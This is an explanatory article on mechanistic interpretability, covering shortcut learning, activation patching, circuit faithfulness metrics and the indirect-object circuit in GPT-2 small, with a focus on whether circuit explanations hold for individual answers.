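# Different internal mechanisms on different inputs, and what can be guaranteed about a single AI answer

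## Internal routes, circuits and what an average score conceals

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large body of examples, and nobody specifies the resulting procedure. Two networks with the same accuracy may therefore work quite differently inside. A single network may also work differently on different inputs. It can run a general procedure on one question, recall a memorised answer to another and follow a surface cue on a third. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover these procedures from a network's internals. Most of their findings describe behaviour averaged over many inputs, so those findings can be wrong about a particular answer.

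A mechanism is a kind of internal computation that turns inputs into outputs, and many inputs may share the same one. A route is the mechanism, or mix of mechanisms, that produced a particular answer. A shortcut is a route that skips the computation the task calls for and relies instead on a cue that usually, but not always, goes with the right answer.

### The horse photographs

A well-known example of a shortcut comes from image recognition. In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), Bach, Montavon and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs used to test programs that name the objects in a picture. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of program that summarises small patches of an image statistically and then scores the whole image. The two programs scored almost the same on horses, with an average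 precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older classifier. Average precision here measures how well a program ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one.

The team then looked at individual photographs. Their method passes the output score backwards through the classifier and divides it among the pixels, so that the shares add up to the score and form a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner.

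In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), largely the same group, later clustered the heatmaps of all the horse photographs and found four strategies: one cluster centred on horse and rider, another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, in portrait and in landscape pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag. The classifier no longer found a horse in one of them after the researchers edited the tag out, and it reported a horse in a picture of a sports car after they pasted the tag onto it. Such behaviour is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but had learned to read the faces of the people questioning him, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

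The test score did not reveal any of this. Saying that the model recognised horses by the tag would also have been a poor summary, since most of the horse photographs had no tag. Clustering the deep network's heatmaps showed that it also relied on irrelevant cues, identifying some aeroplanes partly by the uniform padding at the image border. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

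### The parts of a transformer

A heatmap shows which parts of the input mattered, but not what the program did with them. To find that out, researchers have to examine the program's intermediate steps. In almost all language models, these are the steps of a design called the transformer.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-specialists how a transformer works. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention part moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern of which positions to read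 from. A position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector and adds its own contribution.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

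r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the stream after layer i, a(i) the output of that layer's attention and m(i) the output of its MLP. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A network uses the same weights for every input, but its activations, the internal values it computes along the way, differ from one input to the next. One set of weights can therefore hold several mechanisms that different inputs activate. Several mechanisms can also push towards the same answer at once, because every part of the network adds its output to a shared sum.

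### Reading and replacing internal values

The easiest instrument to use is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, such as whether the landmark named in a prompt is in Italy. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists as a standing weakness that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

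Researchers have to change something in a network to learn what it uses. In activation patching, they replace an internal value with the value from another input and see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual steps with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers first run the model on the Louvre prompt and store its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activation at one location in the network with the stored one. They measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat the process for every location of interest. Lincroft and colleagues work through an example in which copying the state at layer 20 from the word "Tower" in an Eiffel Tower prompt into a Colosseum prompt is enough to change the output from "Rome" to "Paris".

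The choice of prompts determines what a patch can reveal. Swapping in an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the components that handle language, but not those that recall the fact. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. The two tests can give different results, for example when either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Disabling one at a time then changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only that would conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching results hold only for the prompts tested.

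An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test whether a part of the network carries a specific variable of a proposed algorithm. Suppose the proposal is that a network adds three numbers by first computing the sum of the first two. Researchers copy the activations said to hold that sum during 4 + 5 + 6 into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the proposal is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. Under the strict definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), the algorithm describes the network only if such predictions hold for every input and every intervention, so a single mismatch refutes it. Researchers also use a graded measure, interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This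 makes the test usable on large networks that fit an algorithm only roughly, but a network can score highly and still handle a minority of inputs in some other way.

### From parts to circuits and graphs

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the part that performs a task. An example is a set of attention heads that supplies "Mary" at the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the common method for finding a circuit. Researchers estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer for each example in a dataset, average the estimates, and keep adding the highest-ranked connections until the circuit reproduces enough of the model's behaviour. This method produces a single circuit without checking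 whether the examples share a mechanism, and Rai and colleagues' evidence suggests that the circuit can mix several mechanisms.

An attribution graph maps which internal features influenced which others as a model went from one prompt to its output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build the graph from a replacement model, in which more interpretable units called features stand in for the MLP neurons. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the features fail to capture. Its edges are the direct effects of one node on another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found a path from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed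 the Texas features in the model itself and activated California features in their place, the answer became Sacramento.

That second experiment was necessary because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, the replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original, even though its output on the prompt matches exactly once its error terms are included. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model's route. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it.

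### Faithfulness and what it averages over

Researchers judge a circuit mainly by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when they replace everything outside the circuit. Rai and colleagues give the standard formula:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m measures the behaviour, typically as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, such as "Mary" against "John". G is the full model. C is the model with only the circuit intact and everything else replaced, either by activations from a different prompt or by averages over many prompts. The empty set ∅ is the model with the circuit replaced as well. The denominator is the whole effect to be explained, and the numerator is the part the circuit keeps. If m is 4 logits for the full model, 3 for the circuit and −1 for ∅, then f = (3 − (−1))/(4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 0.8. Researchers generally look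 for the smallest circuit that reaches 80% on examples held back for testing. Scores can exceed 1, when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and can drop below 0.

Arora and colleagues write the measure explicitly as one dataset average divided by another. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers. On 900 it uses a mechanism that the circuit captures fully, so the circuit scores 1.0 there. On the other 100 it uses a different mechanism, and the circuit scores 0.2. If the full-model effect m(G) − m(∅) is the same size for every answer, the overall score is

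(900 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.92

The circuit passes comfortably, even though it gives the wrong explanation of how the model reached one in ten of its answers. A circuit that scored 0.92 on every answer would get the same average. The unusual answers could increase from 100 to 250 before the score fell to 0.80. A ratio of averages also gives more weight to answers with larger effects. Halving the effect on the 100 unusual answers would raise the score to about 0.96, although the circuit would explain them no better than before.

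Scoring each answer separately, instead of averaging, can also mislead. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, confirm that circuits with good average scores can score very differently on single examples, but they argue that the extreme values often come from the way the metric is built. The metric divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so the same absolute miss lowers the score more when the full effect is small. A circuit that falls short of the full model by half a logit scores 0.9 if the full effect is 5 logits, but 0 if the full effect is half a logit. A low score on one answer is therefore a reason to look closer, but it does not establish a second mechanism, which the example of the 1,000 answers assumes.

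The average score also depends on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that a known circuit's score changes with whether components or connections are replaced, and with the source of the replacement values. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits of equal size, using circuits that four discovery methods had produced on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher score was worse at reproducing the model's answers to unseen prompts. That score measured how closely the output probabilities matched, but similar reversals occurred with logit differences. The researchers argue that the reversals happen partly because replacing everything outside a circuit gives the remaining parts inputs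 unlike those they receive in the intact model. The metrics are still far from random. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits outranked all 100 random sets of connections of the same size, though beating a random set is a low standard for an explanation that somebody means to rely on.

### Three strengths of claim

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two questions that have driven interpretability research: why a model made a particular decision, and how it solves a general class of problems. Mechanistic interpretability took up the second question, on the hypothesis that networks generalise because many inputs share a computation. If all the inputs in a class share a computation, an explanation of the class covers each of them. If some take another route, there are at least three possibilities for what the explanation has established.

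- An average claim is true over a dataset: on these 1,000 answers, the circuit recovers 92% of the effect.
- A random-draw claim attaches an error rate to the next answer from the same source: the chance that the circuit misdescribes it is, say, 10%.
- A single-answer claim concerns the answer in hand: this one came from the known mechanism. With a stated error bound it becomes a per-example guarantee.

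An average score combines how many answers a circuit misses with how badly it misses them, so a score of 0.92 does not mean the circuit has a 92% chance of describing a randomly drawn answer. To get an error rate, someone has to judge whether the circuit describes each answer in a sample, then count the ones it does not. That rate applies to random draws from the same source, and an overseer cannot tell from it which answers are the exceptions.

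This is good enough for many uses. Someone who runs a model over a million product descriptions can accept a known share of odd routes, because each error does little harm and the total is predictable. But an overseer deciding whether to let a model delete a database or change a patient's dose is judging a single action, and later successes won't offset the harm if it goes wrong. The cases that reach the overseer may also be unlike the rest. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 answers recommend something irreversible, and that all 20 are among the 100 that the circuit fails to describe. The circuit then fails on 10% of all the answers but on 100% of the ones that matter. Somebody who chooses inputs to trigger the unusual route could produce the same mismatch. The overseer wants to know whether the answer awaiting approval was produced in the way that earlier testing covered.

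Knowing the route doesn't establish that the answer is right. A model that relied on the tag in the horse photographs was still correct that they showed horses, and a sound general procedure can still give a wrong answer. If the overseer could easily check the answer directly, the route would hardly matter. Knowing the route is valuable when checking is slow or impossible before the action has to be taken, and the overseer trusts the answer mainly because the model did well on similar cases by a mechanism that should carry over.

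One answer may also draw on several mechanisms at once, so a claim about it needs more careful wording than "the model used mechanism A". In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found that the two-step path through Texas operated alongside a shortcut. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the same model reached "basketball" partly through features specific to Jordan and partly through a general tendency to name a sport after the word "sport". They call such parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception". A useful claim about one answer would therefore state how much the known mechanism contributed, or whether the answer would have been the same without the others.

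Attribution graphs come closest to this in form, since each describes a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They caution that if they examined a model with their present methods and found nothing wrong, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed the computation that mattered.

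## Finding the indirect object: one task, several circuits

A language model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. The subject, John, appears twice, and the indirect object, Mary, appears once. A program can produce thousands of these prompts by filling fixed templates with different names, places and objects, and checking an answer means checking one word. The prompts are so alike that a model might plausibly handle them all in the same way.

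### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 prompts, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average. The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output along a particular path with its value from a sentence about three unrelated people, kept the heads where this changed the answer most, and then searched for the heads that fed into those. They interpreted the resulting 26 heads as a three-step procedure: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the one that remains.

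The main types of head have these jobs in the example:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
- Induction heads also act at the second "John" and supply the same information by a longer path. Previous token heads first mark the word after the first "John", and the induction heads pick up that mark.
- S-inhibition heads act at the last word, "to". They read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name.
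- Name mover heads also act at "to". They attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The S-inhibition heads carry both the repeated name and its position in the sentence, and the position has the larger effect.

The 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference when everything outside the circuit was replaced by averages. But Wang and colleagues also found that disabling all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads that do not normally copy the name started to do so. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, nearly as large as the logit difference itself. The circuit was faithful on average, but it was not a complete list of the parts GPT-2 could use to find "Mary".

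### Prompts that repeat both names

The three-step procedure should fail when both names repeat, because discarding the repeated names leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues wrote such prompts and found that the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. Repeating both names clearly increased errors, but the model still ranked the correct name higher about three times in four.

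In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on altered prompts. They generated 200 DoubleIO prompts, which add a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, and 200 TripleIO prompts, which add a further sentence about Mary.

| Prompt type | Full model (logit difference) | Original circuit (logit difference) | Circuit divided by model |
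|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit outperformed the full model on the prompts where the circuit was expected to fail. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. The original circuit lets information reach the duplicate token heads only from the second mention of the subject, and the knockout disables the corresponding paths from every other word. The isolated circuit therefore always receives a signal identifying the name it should suppress. In the full model, some of the same heads divide their attention between the two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues call the effect "S2 Hacking", after the label for the subject's second mention.

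They then searched for the circuit from scratch on the altered prompts. The new circuits contained all 26 original heads and added only 10 connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO to the original 110. They recovered 0.765 and 0.778 of the model's logit difference. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, but not for the three-step procedure, which gives no right answer on prompts that the model usually gets right. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit did better when the indirect object came first, and one previous token head attended mainly to whichever name came first.

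### Ordinary prompts on which the circuit fails

The circuit can fail without any change to the template. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which the circuit's output differs most from the full model's. The paper combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement activations and measured the KL divergence between the two outputs for all million pairs. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. For "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to", the model's top prediction was "Erica", while the circuit's was often "them".

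Those pairs were a deliberately hard test, because the replacement activations could come from a sentence with a different place and object. When the researchers matched place and object, as earlier tests had done, the average fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83. In one of the worst matched cases, a sentence about Alicia and Steven ended in "Steven gave a kiss to", and the circuit confidently predicted "Steven" where the model predicted "Alicia".

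The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This is a guess, and four of the ten worst unmatched pairs were about giving a basketball. They conclude that the divergences cast doubt on using such circuits to understand the full model, and that safety-critical uses would need more robust circuits. A circuit for another task, completing a range of years, did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction was the same as the model's.

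Other evidence also suggests that the choice of object matters. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, counted GPT-2 small as correct only if the first word it produced was the right name, which is stricter than comparing two names. By that standard, it failed on 93.3% of the prompts in which somebody gave "the keys" and on 7.5% of the rest. A feature labelled as relating to cryptographic keys was active almost exclusively on failed prompts, so it seemed to be the cause. But suppressing it did not improve accuracy on those prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

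The original circuit explains the model's mistakes much less well than its correct answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the circuit chose the same name as the model, scoring the model's right and wrong answers separately. With averages as replacement values, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right and 15.2% of those it got wrong. GPT-2 small rarely errs on this task, so a score over all prompts barely reflects the low agreement on errors. The researchers then added 63 omitted nodes to the circuit, each a single head acting at one kind of position in the sentence, such as the last word. On a fresh set of 26,000 prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, this raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage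 points. Much of what produced the wrong answers was therefore in nodes the original circuit had left out.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

All these tests start from a circuit that describes many prompts at once. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead trace a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, asks why each attention head attended where it did. (ACC stands for attention-causal communication.)

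A head working at word d gives every word s that it can read a score:

A′(d, s) = x(d)ᵀ Ω x(s)

Here x(d) and x(s) are the vectors at the two positions, and Ω is a matrix that comes from the head's weights. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites Ω as a sum of simpler pieces:

Ω = Σ σ(k) u(k) v(k)ᵀ

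Each piece k raises the score when x(d) points along the direction u(k) and x(s) points along v(k). The size of the increase depends on the strength σ(k). A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs of directions, which ACC++ uses as follows.

1. It fixes one attention decision, such as a name mover at "to" attending to "Mary".
2. It splits the vector at "to" into the outputs of all the earlier components that wrote to it, and splits each output along the 64 directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
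3. It ranks the candidates by their contribution to the share of attention on "Mary". The ranking uses integrated gradients, which add up each candidate's effect as the scores grow from zero to their actual values. A candidate that raises the score of every word equally gets no credit, because the shares stay the same.
4. It removes candidates from the top of the ranking until the share falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that explain the decision.
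5. It does the same for the vectors of the words being read, then moves to the earlier heads that wrote the signals and repeats the process for their attention decisions.

The trace starts from the components that directly raise the score of the right answer and stops when no attention decisions remain to explain. For this task, the threshold is two and a half times an even share of attention, or 2.5 divided by the number of words the head can attend to. With 15 words, that is about 0.17. The method needs only one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model), because the stored values are enough to recompute each head's attention. It uses no second prompt or replacement model.

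Franco and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M (a small open research model) and Google's larger Gemma-2 2B. The table gives the average size of a circuit for one IOI prompt.

| Model | Nodes | Edges | Interpretable signals | What the circuits group by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85 | 154 | 63% | Order of the names |
| Pythia-160M | 76 | 147 | 50% | Wording of the template |
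| Gemma-2 2B | 87 | 215 | 31% | Neither one clearly |

An earlier version of the method produced graphs with 7,086 edges for Gemma-2 2B, too many for anyone to read.

To count as "interpretable" here, a signal only needed a short description that a language model judged to fit passages where the signal was strong significantly more often than random passages. Another model wrote the description from 40 passages in which the signal was strongest, and the judge was tested on 20 of those and 20 random ones. The judge's median accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50, so the descriptions are better than chance, but many are loose.

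### How the circuits group

To compare circuits, Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 prompts from 15 wordings and two name orders, and kept those that the model answered correctly. The two orders are ABBA, where the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John … John gave"), and BABA, where the subject comes first ("John and Mary … John gave"). They treated each circuit as a set of edges, each labelled with the direction that carried its signal. The distance between two circuits is 1 minus the fraction of their combined labelled edges that they share. For example, two circuits of 150 labelled edges with 100 in common have 200 distinct ones between them, so their distance is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5. A clustering algorithm then merged the closest circuits step by step.

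The GPT-2 circuits fell into two clean groups, one for each name order, with no clear subdivision by wording. Random noise in the tracing could not have sorted the prompts so neatly. Pythia's circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording. Gemma's tended somewhat to separate by name order, but several groups mixed name orders and wordings. In general, the groups became more distinct as the researchers described the circuits in more detail, from the components alone to the connections between them and then to the directions, so a list of the active heads alone would have missed much of the difference.

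The contrast in GPT-2 is clearest at head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the original name movers. This head moves the right name to the output in both groups, but different signals guide it. Franco and colleagues compared the most typical circuit from each group and found that the combined signals arriving at the word "to" pointed in partly opposite directions.

Their BABA example is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes a matching signal at "to". Head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. The same signal was also strong in computer code where a "2" follows a "1" or a "y" follows an "x", so it seems to concern order in general rather than people.

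This cue would pick the wrong person in an ABBA prompt, where the right answer is the first of the pair. The signals for ABBA prompts have vaguer descriptions, such as a word that completes a sequence or mirrors an earlier element. Both circuits also use a signal that marks the answer as a proper noun. The circuits differ in how they single out the right name, but they share the final copying step. A language model wrote the signal descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

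Pythia's groups seem to reflect a smaller difference. In one wording, two people were working at a store, and in another they were commuting to a station. The typical circuits for the two matched closely, but the second wording contains an extra "to", and Pythia used an additional signal to mark the later "to" as the one that introduces the recipient. That looks more like adapting to the sentence than finding the answer in a new way. The distance between circuits does not distinguish these two possibilities, and transfer tests between prompt variants are needed to show whether a circuit from one group also works on another.

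The researchers also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. In Gemma they grouped by language alone. Most of the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages, but the signals between them often differed. Circuits for closely related languages were more alike. In mGPT, the correlation between the difference in circuits and the languages' genetic distance was 0.88, though this was calculated from only six pairs of languages.

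*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) suggests that the mechanism is more uniform. It describes a small set of directions, or "core", at the second mention of the repeated name in six models, including GPT-2 small. On sentences and names held back for testing, this core alone matched the network's choice on 95% to 100% of prompts, in both name orders. Both results can be true, because the core isolates the information that distinguishes one name from the other at a single word, whereas ACC++ compares everything that guided attention along the way. Different mechanisms could pass information through the same core.

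### What a trace establishes about one answer

For the prompt about Jack and Kelly, ACC++ supports the causal claim that head 9.9 would not have attended strongly to "Kelly" without certain contributions from certain earlier components. This claim does not depend on averaging over other prompts. Franco and colleagues also removed selected signals from the running model and found that performance on the task changed far more than when they removed random ones. Many of the signals therefore affect answers as well as attention.

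However, the method does not check whether the whole graph would reproduce the answer. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, apply that test to circuits for single prompts. When they used a standard discovery method on one IOI prompt at a time and kept 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, the circuits recovered less than half of the model's performance on average. A single circuit of the same size for the whole dataset recovered about 65% of performance overall. They attribute this to noisy estimates and interactions between connections, which averaging over many prompts partly hides. In one case, circuits from paraphrases explained a prompt better than the circuit from the prompt itself. Wu and Barez did not test ACC++, but their results show that a plausible graph for one prompt can leave out much of what produces the answer.

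ACC++ also doesn't trace what led an MLP to write a signal. It records only that the MLP wrote it. This is a large omission, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could not do the task at all when all the MLPs after the first layer were disabled. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues do follow features through the MLPs, but they take the attention patterns as given. Choosing a lower threshold also produces a larger graph for the same answer.

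Finally, the groups cover only correct answers, because Franco and colleagues left out every prompt on which the model chose the wrong name. It is still unknown whether the model's errors form their own groups or come from the same signals in a different balance.

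## When a different circuit is a different mechanism

The circuits that Franco and colleagues traced for the indirect object task fell into groups, but circuits can differ for several reasons. The model may compute the answer in a different way, or it may carry out the same computation through other connections. The discovery method may also have selected arbitrarily among equally good connections. Two studies from 2026 show how easy it is to miscount mechanisms by counting circuits. Rai and colleagues found single circuits that contained two mechanisms, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits that look different but seem to share one mechanism.

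### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues began with four tasks that a model is unlikely to handle in the same way. One was the indirect object task. In the addition task, the model completes "10 + 50 =". In entity binding, it reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and completes a sentence about what one box contains. In sequence completion, it continues a repeating list of names. For each task, the researchers found a circuit from 600 prompts by the usual averaging method, keeping the top-ranked 5% of connections. They then did the same with datasets split evenly between two tasks, and tested every circuit on 200 new prompts from each task. The table shows the faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta.

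| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit was nearly useless on the other task, so the model apparently adds numbers and looks up boxes by different mechanisms. The mixed circuit worked on both because the discovery method had merged two circuits into one, not because it had found a deeper mechanism that the tasks share. When its connections were compared with those of the single-task circuits, 55% appeared in only the entity-binding circuit, 15% in only the addition circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Averaging over the mixture halves the score of a connection that matters to only one task, but such a connection can still rank in the top 5% if most of the others matter to neither.

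The same thing happened in all ten combinations of model and task pair that the researchers tried with this ranking method, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. With a cruder estimate of each connection's effect, however, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding. The proportions in the dataset also matter. When GPT-2 small's circuit came from sequence-completion prompts alone, it did worse on the indirect object task than no circuit at all. When 30% of the prompts were indirect object prompts, the resulting circuit reached 88% of a dedicated circuit's score. A mechanism that handles a small share of a dataset may therefore be only partly present in the circuit.

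### Variants of one task

Few researchers would mix addition with boxes by accident, but they could easily mix two forms of the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Related variants differed in one respect, such as the length of a list, the order of the words, or the use of "Person X" in place of a name. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others. They measured the shortfall from variant i to variant j as

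Δ(i→j) = f(C(j), D(j)) − f(C(i), D(j))

where f is faithfulness, C(i) is the circuit found on variant i, and D(j) is the set of test prompts for variant j. Both scores come from the same prompts, so a borrowed circuit does not fail merely because every circuit does badly on them.

Scores from 200 prompts vary by chance, so the researchers estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random samples, with replacement, from that variant's test prompts and measured the difference between the same circuit's scores on both. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the value that 95% of the differences stayed below. The median floor was 5.6 points, on a scale where 100 points is a faithfulness of 1. A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors.

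| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task.

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs in the last column as their strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. Three of them come from changing names to letters in the indirect object task, where each circuit failed on the other's variant in all three models. However, "failure" means doing worse than the variant's own circuit, and some of the failures are slight. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the eighth item in a list scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, which counted as a failure because the fourth item's own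 circuit scored 0.98. In three of the seven pairs, one of the circuits scored above 0.90 on the other's variant, which would easily pass the usual 80% standard. The other four pairs are more convincing, since both circuits scored below 0.80.

The noise floor also covers only the choice of test prompts, not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, which can matter more. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts with names in either order scored 0.73 on those prompts and 0.56 on the letter prompts. A circuit found only on prompts that name the subject first scored higher on both, with 0.85 and 0.77. The letter prompts' own circuit scored 0.83 on the letter prompts. If the subject-first circuit had represented the name prompts, the transfer from names to letters would have been borderline, and only the transfer from letters to names would clearly have failed.

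### The first item and the last

Some of the largest shortfalls occurred when a circuit for one position in a list was tested on questions about another. These prompts put eight items in eight boxes and asked about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first item scored 0.27 on questions about the last item, compared with 0.93 for the last item's own circuit. (The main text of the paper gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) But the last-item circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first item, higher than the first item's own circuit. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their combined connections, while those for the first and last items shared 41%.

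Position may matter because models have more than one way to look up an item. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied entity binding in nine models and ten tasks, and described three mechanisms. If a text contains "Ann loves pie" and the question is who loves pie, the positional mechanism retrieves "Ann" by its position in the text. The lexical mechanism uses the word "pie" to find the name bound to it. The reflexive mechanism follows a direct pointer to "Ann".

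An interchange intervention can test whether a model looks up a fact by its position or by its wording. *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, illustrates this with a pair of prompts. One reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" and the other "Joe loves tea, Ann loves pie". Both ask what Ann loves. Suppose researchers copy the internal state that guides the lookup from the second prompt into the first. If that state records that Ann's pair comes second, the model should now answer "jam". If it records the name "Ann", the answer should still be "ale".

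Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, where models supplement it with the other two. A causal model that combined all three predicted next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. On this account, a model may use the same mechanisms in different proportions on two prompts, so the question of whether it handles both by the same mechanism has no yes-or-no answer.

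The two sets of results only partly fit together. The combined account explains why a circuit for one position might do poorly at another. But if position is least reliable in the middle, the circuits for the first and last items should have more in common with each other than with those for the middle items. Rai and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the circuits for the first and last items overlapped least. In Llama, neither of these two circuits transferred to the other's position. The model may locate the two ends of a list through different connections, even if it uses position at both.

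### Grouping examples before looking for circuits

To avoid merging mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples into groups, then finding a circuit for each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery.

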